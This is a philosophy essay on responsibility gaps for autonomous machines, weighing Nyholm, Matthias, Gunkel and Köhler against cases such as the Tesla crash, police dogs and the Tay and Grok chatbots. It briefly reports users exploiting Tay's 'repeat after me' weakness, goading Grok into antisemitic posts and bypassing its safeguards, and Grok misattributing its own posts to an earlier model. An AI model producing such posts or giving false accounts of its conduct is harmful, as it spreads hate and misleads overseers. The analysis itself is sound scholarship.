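With its assumptions spelled out, Nyholm's argument against the gap goes roughly like this:

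1. People can be responsible for the harm a machine does even if they could neither predict nor fully control it.
2. So a machine threatens human responsibility only if it is an independent agent.
3. A machine is not an independent agent if it pursues goals that people set, under the authority of people who can stop it, take over or update it.
4. Today's automated cars and military robots are machines of this kind.
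5. When such a machine causes harm, the people who started, supervised and managed it are responsible.
6. So the harm leaves no responsibility gap, only the question of how to divide the responsibility among these people.

Nyholm supports his claim about prediction and control with the example of a piece of equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm. Its user knows it is dangerous and that he can't predict or control it, but he uses it anyway. If it hurts someone, he is responsible. This is a good reply to Sparrow, who excuses programmers partly because they can't predict or control what their weapons will do.

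This example is awkward for the rest of Nyholm's argument, though. The user is to blame because he knew about the danger and took the risk, and he would be to blame even if the equipment had no off switch. So the power to stop a machine isn't necessary for responsibility. Nyholm uses that power less directly, to show that the machine isn't independent.

But a machine can lack independence without anyone being to blame for what it does, as the hammer shows. Nyholm could allow for such accidents and still deny that there is a gap. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in a similar way in *The risks of autonomous machines*, without relying on anyone's power to stop the machine. They say that some harms by autonomous machines are blameless and that, when blame is appropriate, it falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. Nyholm makes the stronger claim that the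 humans in a collaboration are responsible for what the machine does, and the machine's lack of independence isn't enough to support that claim.

Setting a machine's goal is different from being able to stop it. Suppose a woman tells a car to take her to the grocery store. The car has no pedals or stop button, so she can't intervene once it sets off. On the way, it hits a cyclist. If she knew the car was dangerous, we would blame her, just as we would blame the user of the randomising equipment. If she had good reason to think it was safe, we probably wouldn't. Giving her a stop button she had no time to press would not change either verdict.

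Suppose the car has a stop button on the outside, and a man walking his dog is close enough to press it. The car isn't doing anything for him, and he didn't ask it to go anywhere. He is to blame for not helping if he sees that it is about to hit the cyclist, has plenty of time and just watches, but not if he is looking the other way. In either case, he doesn't have to answer for the car's driving in general, such as a wing mirror it broke round the corner before he saw it.

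The bank robbery gives similar results. An adult who plans the robbery and sends the child in is still guilty of it if he cannot call her back. A customer who could easily take the gun from her but doesn't is not a robber. In Nyholm's example, the adult both has the plan and can step in, so it is easy to overlook that he is guilty because of the plan.

Perhaps the power to stop a machine matters because it shows whose purposes the machine serves. If an owner can stop her car whenever she dislikes its driving but lets it carry on, she seems to accept how it drives. But she can accept only what she knows about. A father who silently watches his daughter rake leaves onto the neighbour's lawn has accepted that, but not a blow with the rake that he didn't see coming.

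Two of Nyholm's own examples also show that a power to interfere with an agent isn't good evidence of whose purposes the agent serves. A referee can stop a footballer, but the footballer is playing for his team, not the referee. Parents can stop a child from playing with her toys, but Nyholm says that she is acting on her own. Who set the agent's goal is much better evidence. A history of updates is good evidence too, because engineers who keep adjusting a car until it drives as they want have put their own preferences into it. This applies to updates made before the crash, such as the one that taught Google's cars to hug the kerb.

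The power to stop does give a person an opportunity to prevent harm, which matters more if the person has a duty to use it. Brown had accepted the job of watching the road and had at least seven seconds to brake. The man with the dog had accepted no such job, so we would expect less of him even if he had the same seven seconds. The power to interfere can therefore be part of the reason for blaming someone, if he had enough warning and time and it was up to him to act.

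### Where Nyholm and Matthias agree

Nyholm limits his argument to machines that people can control, if only indirectly, and can update or at least stop. He accepts that people might lose control over advanced robots and that real responsibility gaps could then appear. But he thinks worries about such machines should not shape our view of the ones we can control. He also says it is "imperative" that people design and use cars and weapons that they can control and can update or at least stop.

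Nyholm and Matthias can therefore agree that if nobody can control, stop or update a machine, the harm it does may leave a responsibility gap. They disagree about how common such machines are. Matthias thinks that more and more machines are beyond anyone's control, while Nyholm thinks that the cars and military robots people typically create and use are not.

Nyholm and Matthias disagree partly about what counts as control. De Jong suggests that they have different ideas of supervision. For Nyholm it is enough that a human could step in and stop the machine, whereas Matthias asks whether an expert can really keep up with it. In the tower with sixteen lifts, the engineer can cut the power and the manufacturer can change the software, so Nyholm would presumably say that people supervise the lifts. Matthias would say that nobody had enough control over the half-hour wait. They could agree on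 the facts of the case and still disagree about whether there was a responsibility gap.

Matthias's stricter idea is better for deciding whether to blame the engineer, who had no reason to step in at the time. Even under it, the Tesla crash doesn't look like a responsibility gap, because Brown had the time and the duty to act.

The Tesla crash is also a poor example of the kind of ignorance Matthias has in mind. Nyholm says little about learning, but Brown's car contained a modest learning machine. According to NHTSA, its camera system used a large set of images of the backs of vehicles to decide what to treat as a target, and the side of a trailer didn't count as one. But this kind of failure was familiar. A research project for the regulator had reported in 2011 that automatic braking could not respond reliably to vehicles crossing the road. None of the manufacturers and suppliers NHTSA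 contacted had designed their systems to do so, even in 2016 models.

In Matthias's argument, manuals list what the machine will do. Tesla's owner's manual, by contrast, included the warning that "many unforeseen circumstances can impair the operation of Autosteer", the part of Autopilot that steers. In effect, Tesla asked drivers to take responsibility because no list could be complete. That request is fair only if a driver can realistically pay attention the whole time.

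Following Nyholm's design advice would mean giving up cars and weapons that nobody can control. Matthias doubts that society would give up useful machines for such a reason. But anyone who knowingly releases a machine that nobody can stop is as open to blame as the user of the randomising equipment. The gap that Nyholm allows for may therefore be narrower than he suggests. It would arise mainly when people reasonably but wrongly believed they could stop a machine.

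### Nyholm's later work

Nyholm kept the main parts of his account in *Humans and Robots* (2020), which has a chapter on human-robot collaborations and responsibility gaps. According to a review of the book, he again compares the people in charge of robots with parents, and he distinguishes types of collaboration by how the humans and robots interact. To find who is responsible, he still asks who supervises the technology, who switches it on, and who monitors and understands it. The reviewer found this a convincing case against treating robot agency as all or nothing.

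Nyholm returned to the subject in 2023 with *Responsibility Gaps, Value Alignment, and Meaningful Human Control over Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a collection edited by Placani and Broadhead. Value alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with human values. Meaningful human control requires that a system responds to the relevant human reasons and that its results trace back to a person who understands it. Both differ from the power to stop a machine, since a car without a brake pedal might still drive exactly as its owner wants, and an owner who can brake may not know why her car swerved. If responsibility requires meaningful human control, Nyholm's question about who understands the car matters at least as much as his question about who can stop it.

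Nyholm developed his account for self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Durt (2022), in another review of *Humans and Robots*, complains that the book leaves the relation between robots and AI vague and doesn't discuss borderline cases such as some chatbots. Chatbots are harder to fit into the account than cars because the user sets the goal of each conversation, and the company, though it can update the model, usually has nobody watching when it produces a harmful answer.

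## Two chatbots corrected after the harm (Tay, 2016, and Grok, 2025)

Microsoft took its chatbot Tay off Twitter within 24 hours of releasing it, and the company xAI disabled its chatbot Grok on the social network X about 16 hours after a faulty update. Both companies used their power to stop the bots, but only after the bots had published racist or antisemitic posts. Withdrawing a chatbot prevents further posts, but it may not settle who should answer for the earlier ones.

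### Tay

Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. The experimental program imitated a young American woman in conversations on Twitter and two messaging services. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that within hours Tay was repeating racist and political remarks, and later began to produce its own. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016) also reported sexist and xenophobic slurs.

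On the Thursday, a Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". The next day, the company's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised. He wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack" (quoted in The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, *Microsoft creates human like chatbot*, 2016). He added, "We take full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time."

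At least one of the weaknesses was simple. If a user tweeted "repeat after me" at Tay, it would repeat the rest of the message. This requires no learning, and Microsoft could have described it in the sort of manual Matthias has in mind. A user who made Tay repeat a slur this way was the slur's author. The posts that Tay composed itself fit Matthias's account better. Microsoft had trained it on public data and designed it to change as it talked to people, so nobody at the company wrote or chose those posts.

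In *Mind the gap*, the philosopher David Gunkel (2017) uses Tay as an example of a responsibility gap. He finds Lee's apology unsatisfying because Microsoft accepts responsibility for failing to anticipate the tweets but not for the tweets themselves. He compares the company to a parent who apologises for a teenage daughter and sends her to her room.

Gunkel is right about what Lee's words cover, but it is not clear what else Lee should have accepted. The man who ignored the sign next to the treadmill button is to blame for Mary's broken arm because he failed to find out what the button did. Similarly, if Microsoft carelessly released a bot that strangers could easily get to produce slurs, it is to blame for the slurs. An editor who prints readers' letters without reading them is in much the same position, because he has to answer for printing them even though he didn't write them.

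Microsoft has an excuse on the strict view of foresight, because nobody there had foreseen this particular trick. But Lee's statement shows that the company expected people to try to abuse Tay, which is enough to meet the knowledge condition on the looser view. Even on the strict view, Tay is a poor example of a responsibility gap, because the users who set out to make it post slurs knew what they were doing.

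Microsoft has less of an excuse for what happened a week later. On 30 March it accidentally put Tay back on Twitter while testing it, and Tay posted some tweets about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. These tweets seem milder than the earlier ones, but by then Microsoft knew how Tay could behave. It also had a duty to keep Tay offline after withdrawing it.

### Grok and the update of 7 July

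Elon Musk's company xAI built Grok, which replies to people on X when they mention it in a post. According to xAI (2025), at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to code that feeds into the bot accidentally added a set of instructions the company no longer used. The instructions included a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and directions to reply like a human and match the tone and context of the post it was answering.

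The next day, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, according to AFP's *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025). Some users were trying to get such replies. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) mentions neo-Nazi accounts that goaded the bot into recommending a second Holocaust.

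Staff at xAI noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot on X at 3:13 pm. They then deleted the old instructions, ran simulations of the conversations that had gone wrong, and added new monitoring and pre-release checks. X removed some of the posts. At the end of the week the company apologised for "the horrific behavior that many experienced", as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

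xAI named an update as the cause and said the fault had nothing to do with the underlying language model. If that is right, Grok was unlike Matthias's lift, which changed its own settings after installation. People at xAI changed Grok, although not in the way they intended. Nyholm treats the power to update a machine as a sign that people are in charge of it, and people at xAI were in charge of Grok. But if nobody had been able to update Grok that night, most of these posts would presumably never have appeared.

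This makes responsibility easier to trace than in Tay's case. Nobody at xAI wrote the posts, but somebody there had written the instructions, and somebody released the update that brought them back. The company says it tests each new model before connecting it to the bot, then tests the two together. These tests evidently didn't catch the old instructions, and xAI promised new pre-release checks, which suggests it thought the old ones were inadequate.

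The update may not explain everything. The Associated Press's *Musk's AI company scrubs posts after Grok chatbot makes comments praising Hitler* (2025) reports that Grok had shared several antisemitic posts since Friday 4 July, when Musk announced that it had improved significantly. If any of these came before the night of 7 July, the update didn't cause them. Musk partly blamed users, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. This fits with the instruction to match the tone of other people's posts. But Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references were unprompted, so users can't be to blame for those.

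The power to stop Grok matters most for the posts of 8 July that came after xAI had noticed the problem. Overnight, staff apparently didn't know about it. But even if they first noticed just before noon, they left the bot running for another three hours while they investigated, when they could have switched it off first. xAI now had both the warning and the power to act, as in the case of the later Therac-25 patients, so it has much less of an excuse for the afternoon's posts than for those of the night before.

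xAI made another change a week later. Its newly released version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that the company rewrote the chatbot's instructions to stop this. One of Nyholm's questions for finding the responsible person is whose preferences a machine follows. By that test, a company that keeps rewriting a chatbot's instructions until it likes the answers is a good candidate for responsibility.

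### After the posts had gone

Although xAI was already taking posts down, a Turkish court banned Grok for insulting President Erdoğan and others, and Poland's digital minister said he would report it to the European Commission.

In France the dispute has lasted much longer. In November 2025, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection, a claim long associated with Holocaust denial. The Independent's *France investigates Elon Musk's Grok chatbot over Holocaust denial claims* reported that Grok was giving historically accurate answers within days, but that the Paris prosecutor had added the posts to a criminal investigation of X. Grok also posted that its reply was wrong and had been deleted, according to NDTV's *French Prosecutors Seek Charges Against Elon Musk's X Over Child Abuse Content*. In May 2026 the prosecutor still asked judges to place xAI,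 X, Musk and X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino under formal investigation, Reuters reported in *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

The French investigation covers several other matters, including sexual images, and it may not end in convictions. A court might also convict a company that hardly anyone would blame morally. Still, the prosecutor seems right not to treat a correction as settling the question. A newspaper that rightly retracts a libel still has to answer for having printed it.

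### Where the instrumental theory comes from

Gunkel thinks Tay is a problem for the instrumental theory of technology. He introduces the theory with a passage by the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who said everyone knows two answers to the question of what technology is, that it is a means to an end and that it is a human activity. Heidegger thought the two answers belong together because choosing ends and finding the means to them is a human activity. The theory covers jet airliners as well as hand tools.

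Another philosopher, Andrew Feenberg, calls this the most widely accepted view of technology. He says it treats tools as neutral, so we have to judge what people do with them. Jean-François Lyotard likewise held that technology is about efficiency, not truth, justice or beauty. A corkscrew, for example, can be better or worse at opening bottles, but it can't be unjust.

Several writers have used the theory to deny that computers can be moral agents. Deborah Johnson, who wrote an influential textbook on computer ethics, described her subject in 1985 as the study of human beings and society. Two decades later she still held that computer systems, however independently they behave, will be products of human decisions and can never be moral agents. Joanna Bryson, who works on AI, argues that robots exist only because people deliberately decided to create them. People also determine a robot's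 goals, sometimes only indirectly by deciding how it will acquire its intelligence, so Bryson concludes that robots are "entirely our responsibility".

Bryson's word "indirectly" extends the theory to learning machines. Microsoft decided that Tay would learn from strangers on Twitter, even though it didn't decide what Tay would post.

Defenders of the theory also think that blaming machines does harm, because it lets people escape blame. Helen Nissenbaum calls this using the computer as a scapegoat. She gives the example of a bank clerk who blames the computer for a mistake. Once everyone accepts this explanation, nobody asks what the clerk or the programmer did.

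Grok has made this kind of excuse easier, because it can produce the explanation itself. Shortly before xAI disabled it on 8 July, it posted that its earlier remarks were "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration", according to PolitiFact (2025), but xAI later blamed the instructions and not the model. In January 2026 several news outlets reported that Grok had apologised for generating sexualised images of minors. A user had asked it for the apology, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out, and xAI had said nothing for days. User Mag's *Is anyone going to take accountability* objected to the headlines because a chatbot is a software tool and can't regret anything or take responsibility. This is the instrumental theory, and in this case it directed attention to xAI.

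### Three developments that strain the theory

Gunkel doesn't reject the instrumental theory for lawnmowers and telephones, but he thinks that autonomous technology, machine learning and social robots show its limits.

He explains what is new about autonomous technology using a distinction from Karl Marx. A worker uses a tool, whereas a machine takes the worker's place and uses the tools itself. Similarly, a self-driving car replaces the driver, not the car. On 4 February 2016, NHTSA told Google that it would treat the self-driving system, rather than anyone in the car, as the driver.

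But ten days later, one of Google's cars hit a bus in Mountain View, and Google said that it bore some responsibility. Someone still answered for the crash, even though the software had been called the driver. Similarly, when a mill owner replaces his weavers with power looms, customers still complain to him about the cloth.

Gunkel's examples of machine learning are Tay and AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016. AlphaGo learned from human games and from playing against itself. Thore Graepel, one of its creators, said its moves were "out of our hands" and that the team had no idea what it would play. Gunkel notes that most reports credited the program, not the engineers, with the victory. He thinks such systems open the responsibility gap Matthias described, because their makers design them to do things that the makers can't anticipate or fully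 control.

This argument concludes too quickly that the result was unpredictable because the individual moves were. Graepel couldn't predict AlphaGo's next move, but he had good reason to expect it to play strong Go, because his team had built it to do so. The team surely deserves a good deal of credit for the win. Similarly, Microsoft could have guarded against slurs without knowing which one Tay would post.

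Gunkel is careful not to claim that AlphaGo or Tay is morally responsible. He points out that AlphaGo could not answer questions about its moves, so its programmers and other observers had to explain them. Chatbots can now explain themselves at length, but Grok's mistaken account of its own posts shows that a system can produce an explanation without being answerable.

His example of a social robot is Jibo, a small home robot. Its makers' 2014 promotional video showed a car, a house and a toothbrush as things, then a family photograph as what matters, and placed Jibo "somewhere in between". In experiments, people have responded socially to computers and felt for robots even when they knew they were machines. American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their robots names and battlefield promotions, and mourned them when they were destroyed.

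Most of this discussion is about what people owe to robots, not who answers for the harm robots do. But how a company presents a machine may affect whom people blame. Microsoft made Tay talk like a teenage girl, which makes it more natural to think of the chatbot as a misbehaving child and of Microsoft as its embarrassed parent.

### Gunkel's three responses

Gunkel considers three responses to these developments. The first is to apply the instrumental theory more strictly and treat every robot as a tool, as Bryson proposes in an essay with the deliberately provocative title "Robots Should be Slaves". This keeps humans responsible and fits existing law on product liability and professional malpractice.

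Gunkel worries that it would also make developers too cautious. If Microsoft's engineers had expected to answer for Tay's posts, they might have hesitated to release it. He admits that such caution could be good, as it is in testing medicines. In Tay's case, it is hard to see what harm it would have done. In a footnote on Gunkel, de Jong observes that Volvo, Google and Mercedes had already announced that they would accept full responsibility for crashes caused by their autonomous cars, so some developers evidently see responsibility as a selling point.

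Gunkel also worries that people who treat sociable robots as slaves may come to behave worse towards one another, much as Kant thought that cruelty to animals makes people cruel to humans. But even if both worries are justified, they are about the effects of adopting the instrumental theory and don't show that it is wrong about who is to blame.

The second response is machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that behave in morally acceptable ways. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen argue that a machine could do this without being conscious or understanding much. People might then hold it accountable to some degree, as the law already does with companies, which aren't conscious either. This would fit the intuition that whoever or whatever makes a decision should answer for it.

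It would also require people to rethink who counts morally, and the machines might lack what makes a person responsible. Terry Winograd compares rule-following machines to bureaucrats who apply a procedure without caring about the result. Mark Coeckelbergh compares them to psychopaths, who can follow moral rules but feel no compassion. Grok's problem was more ordinary, in that it followed the wrong instructions. If good behaviour depends on rules that people write and can replace overnight, then machine ethics still leaves responsibility with those people.

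The third response is to share responsibility between humans and machines. F. Allan Hanson argues that people and the things they use act together as "extended agencies", which bear responsibility jointly. Johnson denies that computers are moral agents, but thinks that computer systems' behaviour involves three kinds of intentionality: the designer's, the system's and the user's. Gunkel likes the realism of this approach, since hardly anyone acts without the help of other people, organisations and technology.

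The drawback is that someone still has to decide how much responsibility each part bears, and everyone involved can try to pass it on. Low-ranking defendants at Nuremberg blamed their superiors, while American leaders blamed the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib on a few soldiers. After the 2008 financial crisis, responsibility was spread so widely that nobody seemed to bear it. If the machine can also be held responsible, people can blame it too, which is particularly convenient because it can't object.

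Gunkel doesn't choose among the three responses. He concludes that people are responsible for how they choose among them, which is true but leaves open who is to blame for Tay.

### Verbeek on what tools do to people

Peter-Paul Verbeek, another philosopher whom Gunkel discusses under shared responsibility, claims that technologies help shape what people want and do, rather than only serving purposes people already have. He concludes that moral agency lies in neither humans alone nor technology alone.

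In the Tesla crash, for example, Joshua Brown used Autopilot to help him drive but paid less attention because he had it. Tay may have had a similar effect on its users. Some people who would never post a slur under their own name might enjoy getting a corporate chatbot to post one, and they could not have wanted to do that before the chatbot existed. Grok and its users influenced each other, because the old instructions made Grok echo the tone of a thread, and xAI says it finally disabled the bot because abusive use was increasing.

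De Jong remarks that Nyholm seems to assume the instrumental theory throughout, and even to favour applying it strictly, without explicitly considering how technologies might change what people want or what they can be responsible for. The criticism is fair. Nyholm treats a machine as part of a human collaboration because it pursues goals that people gave it. If the machine also helped give people those goals, it is less clear who is directing whom.

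But Verbeek's claim does little to support a responsibility gap. De Jong quotes Verbeek's view that seeing the moral significance of technologies "makes us more responsible, rather than less". A designer who knows that a product will tempt or distract its users has one more thing to guard against. The user who was tempted is still to blame for the slur, and Microsoft may be to blame for not expecting the temptation. Verbeek gives Nyholm a reason to examine designers more closely, and Nyholm's questions about preferences and understanding already allow him to do so.

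### The instrumentalist's answer

The instrumentalist can reply to Gunkel that the humans involved did answer for these chatbots, without needing a new theory of moral agency. Microsoft and xAI both apologised for words that nobody there had written. Lee spoke of full responsibility for the oversight, and xAI traced the posts to its own update.

This is good evidence of how people think about chatbots, but weaker evidence of who deserves the blame. Like the general who accepts "blank check" responsibility for his machines, a company may apologise because it is expected to or because it is good for business. Microsoft and Musk had both pointed to users before the apologies came. The companies' earlier conduct is a better reason to hold them responsible. Microsoft released a bot with an obvious weakness, and xAI released a faulty update and left the bot running after it noticed the result.

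The instrumental theory also doesn't settle which humans should answer for the harm. A tool has a maker and a user, and each can blame the other. In January 2026, X blamed users for asking Grok for illegal images of minors and offered no apology for how Grok worked, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reported in July that xAI was suing a user it accused of bypassing Grok's safeguards to make illegal images. The French site Developpez.com, in *xAI d'Elon Musk, ne pouvant plus nier que Grok génère du contenu*, interpreted the lawsuit as xAI's attempt to present itself as the supplier of a neutral tool, so that only the user would be liable.

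If the accusation is true, the user is plainly to blame. But that doesn't show that xAI's safeguards were good enough, and both could be at fault. To assign blame, we have to ask what each of them knew and could have prevented, as the control and knowledge conditions already require.

Someone who believes in the responsibility gap can still object that nobody at Microsoft controlled what Tay posted, whereas a carpenter controls his hammer. Sebastian Köhler, who defends the view that these machines are tools, replies that people can be responsible for what a tool does even when they don't fully control it.

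## Answering for a tool one cannot fully control: the police dog and the epileptic driver

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, agrees with Nyholm about who is responsible when a supervised car does harm, but for a different reason. He grants that such a car has supervised agency and accepts Nyholm's verdicts on the driver, the car company and the adult who robs a bank with a child. But he denies that the car and its driver act together. He thinks people answer for the car as they do for other things they use, including animals.

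### Acting together

Philosophers who study joint action agree that two friends who go for a walk together have a shared intention, and that two strangers who happen to walk side by side don't, even if they take exactly the same steps. They disagree about what a shared intention is. Two well-known answers would rule out sharing an intention with a machine. Margaret Gilbert thinks that people who do something together take on obligations to each other, and a car can't have obligations. John Searle thinks that intending something as a "we" is a basic biological capacity, which a car lacks.

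Köhler therefore tests Nyholm's claim against a theory that gives it a better chance, Michael Bratman's. According to Bratman, Anna and Ben have a shared intention to move a sofa if they meet three conditions:

1. Anna intends that the two of them move the sofa, and so does Ben.
2. Each intends that they do it because both of them have this intention, and in a way that fits both their plans. Anna may prefer the stairs and Ben the lift, but neither means to override the other.
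3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

A woman riding home in a self-driving car need not meet even the first condition. She intends to use the car to get home. The car, if it intends anything, intends to drive to her address. It will get her home just as well if neither intends that they drive there together. Köhler leaves open whether a machine could be built to share intentions with people, but he thinks most uses of AI don't require shared intentions.

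Nyholm could reply that he has a chain of command in mind, as he has written elsewhere. A sergeant and a private can act together although only one of them gives orders. Scott Shapiro has suggested extending Bratman's theory to such cases as follows. The person in charge intends the subordinate to include her orders in his own plans and to change whatever conflicts with them. The subordinate intends to do so, and both know this. But Shapiro's extension changes only how their plans come to fit together. The sergeant and the private must still both intend that they carry out the task together, so the car fails to meet the theory's conditions for the same reason as before.

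Köhler's argument shows that supervising a machine isn't enough to make it a partner. Nyholm could give up the word "together" and keep much of the rest of his account, since, as Köhler points out, Nyholm's five questions are the ones we would ask after an accident with a tool. The change would still matter, because partners presumably answer for whatever they do together, while someone who uses a tool answers for how he chose, prepared and handled it. The standard for tools gives a better result for the father whose daughter hits a playmate with the rake, since he isn't to blame merely because the raking was his idea.

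Köhler even thinks the bank robber is guilty because he uses the child as an instrument. Köhler admits that a child has goals and interests of her own, which makes the robbery morally more complicated than a car journey, but he doesn't think this changes who is responsible.

### The police dog

Animals make a good comparison because people use them as tools, yet they act for themselves and nobody can justly blame them. A police dog decides how to chase a suspect, within the limits of its training, and its handler can call it off. If the dog bites a passer-by, we can ask what the handler did wrong without first settling whether she and the dog share an intention, even though she might well call the two of them a team.

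Köhler doesn't try to give a complete list of the duties involved, but he mentions enough to show what each person owes:

- The *trainer* must prepare the dog properly for its job, make sure that a handler can keep reasonable control of it, and train it in a way that reduces the danger.
- The *seller*, who is often also the trainer, must check that the dog meets these standards, tell buyers about the risks and see that they know how to handle it.
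- The *handler* must know the risks, use the dog only for work that suits its training, protect bystanders and avoid treating the dog in ways that make it more dangerous. She must not set it on innocent people.

If the dog bites a passer-by, everyone who neglected one of these duties is to blame. Suppose the trainer never taught the dog to let go on command, and the seller knew this but kept quiet. Then both are to blame, but a handler who had no way of finding out is not.

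The same duties apply to the Tesla crash. Tesla warned its customers about the risks, as a seller should. But the National Transportation Safety Board criticised the car's design for letting Joshua Brown disengage from driving for so long, which looks like a failure in the trainer's duty to keep the user in reasonable control. Brown, as the handler, neglected his own duty to watch the road.

Köhler thinks that designers and users of AI have even stricter duties than dog breeders and handlers, because they have more control over their machines. That greater control is doubtful for neural networks, whose designers can choose everything that goes into the training without knowing what the network has learned. People have also lived with dogs for thousands of years and know roughly what a dog may do wrong, but they have no such experience with a new kind of machine. This inexperience hardly excuses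 the machine's makers, since we would expect a trainer who wanted to sell an unfamiliar animal as a guard to study it for longer than he would a dog.

### A five per cent risk

Köhler sees no difference that could matter for responsibility between using a dog and using a machine that works at random, if each has a five per cent chance of harming an innocent bystander. The dog, unlike a hammer or the random machine, in some sense decides whom to harm, but using the dog takes the same chance with somebody else's safety as using the machine.

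That seems right, provided that both users know the chance equally well. A handler may know the chance from the dog's long record, while a new robot has no record. But a new random machine has no record either, so the robot is harder to judge because of ignorance about the risk, not because of its agency.

Whether the users are to blame depends partly on what they were trying to achieve. A 5% risk to a bystander might be acceptable for stopping a gunman in a crowd, but not for catching a shoplifter. It also depends on how often they take the risk. A handler who takes it once will probably hurt nobody. If she takes it twenty times, the chance that at least one bystander gets hurt is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A company that sells a thousand such machines should expect about fifty injuries even if each buyer uses the machine only once, so it can't excuse itself by saying that each injury was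 unlikely.

This matters for self-driving cars, because a risk that is tiny for each owner may be a near certainty for the manufacturer. The manufacturer may still be justified in selling the cars, for instance if they replace human drivers who would have hurt more people. But it needs such a justification, and it can't claim that it didn't expect the crashes.

Köhler also holds people responsible for the harm that occurs when they pursue a goal with an indeterministic machine that puts an innocent person at severe risk. Nyholm says the same about the user of the dangerous randomising equipment. So both accept that a person can be responsible for a harm without having a partner or a stop button.

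### When unpredictability is no excuse

Matthias and Sparrow would object that the makers of a learning machine can't foresee what it will do. Köhler replies that this can mean two things.

A machine may be unpredictable in the sense that nobody can predict how it will go about its task, or whether it will succeed. A chess engine that plays better than any human is unpredictable in this way, but its surprising moves injure nobody. If a commander knows that she can't predict whether or how an armed robot will carry out its task, then sending it into battle is reckless. She can't offer the robot's unpredictability as an excuse, because it is what makes her choice wrong.

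Usually, though, the makers of something like a self-driving car test it until they are reasonably confident that it is reliable. It is unpredictable only in that they can't rule out harm altogether, just as the trainer of a reliable attack dog can't. Users who know about such a risk are often responsible if something goes wrong, depending on how likely and how bad the harm was and whether the designers did their part. If the risk was low enough and everyone took due care, Köhler says that nobody is responsible, but he calls this an accident, as he would with any other tool, and not a responsibility gap.

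Matthias sees an excuse for the manufacturer, but Köhler would ask whether the manufacturer was right to sell a machine it knew so little about. The question is a good one for the lift and the robot dog, where the manufacturer could have set an obvious limit on the machine's behaviour. It is a weaker objection where the manufacturer was merely unlucky, having had good evidence that the machine was safe.

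### The epileptic driver

Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, think that Matthias and Sparrow require too much control. On their reading, both hold that a person must be able to influence a course of events after she has set it in motion to be responsible for it. Their counterexample is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure a few minutes into a journey, loses control of the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She didn't know that she would have a seizure, but she knew that she might, and that it could cause an accident. She could weigh this risk against her wish to drive, and she chose to drive. Lauwaert and Oimann conclude that she is responsible, although she could not prevent the crash once the seizure began.

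Lauwaert and Oimann say the same of an officer who arms a child soldier. If the child goes on to kill civilians, most people would hold the officer responsible, even if he could no longer control what the child did. They see no relevant difference between this officer and a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon.

Whether the epileptic driver is to blame depends on details that Lauwaert and Oimann leave out. If she had a seizure last week and her doctor told her not to drive, she is clearly to blame. If she has had no seizures for many years, takes her medicine, and has her doctor's permission to drive, it is much harder to blame her. If this was the first seizure of her life, she isn't to blame at all. What she knew when she set out can explain these differences, but her loss of control can't, because it is the same in each version. Together, the three versions support Lauwaert and Oimann's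 point better than their single example does.

Matthias might answer that the first driver did have control, because she could have stayed at home. But then he has to accept that control over an earlier choice can be enough for responsibility, and the people who deploy a learning machine usually have that kind of control.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, defends this idea with a precise account of control. He imagines a commander who orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets. The drone mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets and bombs them. On his account, someone controls an outcome if she can give an order such that the outcome would happen if she gave it and would not happen if she didn't. This must hold in all relevantly similar situations as well as the actual one.

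The commander didn't control the bombing of these particular soldiers in this sense, because the same order might have harmed nobody if the situation had been slightly different. But she did control whether there was a risk of such a bombing. She created that risk by sending the drone, and could have avoided it by keeping the drone on the ground. Himmelreich thinks this is enough control to help make her responsible. He understands responsibility broadly, however, so it may only mean that she has to explain what she did and perhaps apologise, which is less than being to blame.

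Himmelreich's account also helps to explain why some powers to stop a machine matter so little. If the commander can recall the drone but her order will arrive after the bombs have fallen, the soldiers die whether she gives it or not. She doesn't control their deaths through that order, just as an engineer doesn't control them by updating the software a week later. Himmelreich says only that his conditions are sufficient for control, so she might control the deaths in some other sense, but it is hard to see how a late recall could give her that control.

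He adds that his claim applies only if the commander had a real choice about deploying the weapon. Matthias could repeat that doing without learning machines is not a realistic option. But if the commander was ordered to use the drone, the same questions apply to whoever gave the order. The nurse at the rural clinic is in a different position, because the cancer program may be her patients' only way to get a diagnosis, which justifies the risk of a false alarm.

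### What the power to stop is for

Like the user of the randomising equipment, the epileptic driver can be responsible for what she has started even if she cannot stop it. The power to stop still matters, because it affects how risky the original choice was.

Suppose the dog has a five per cent chance of harming a bystander when the handler has no command to call it off. If she learns a command that works in time in four out of five cases, the risk falls to one per cent, and she may be justified in sending the dog on a job for which five per cent would have been too much. But if the command really works in only one case out of five, the risk is still four per cent. A handler who trusts the command will then take risks she would have refused without it, so a stop button that seldom works can be worse than none.

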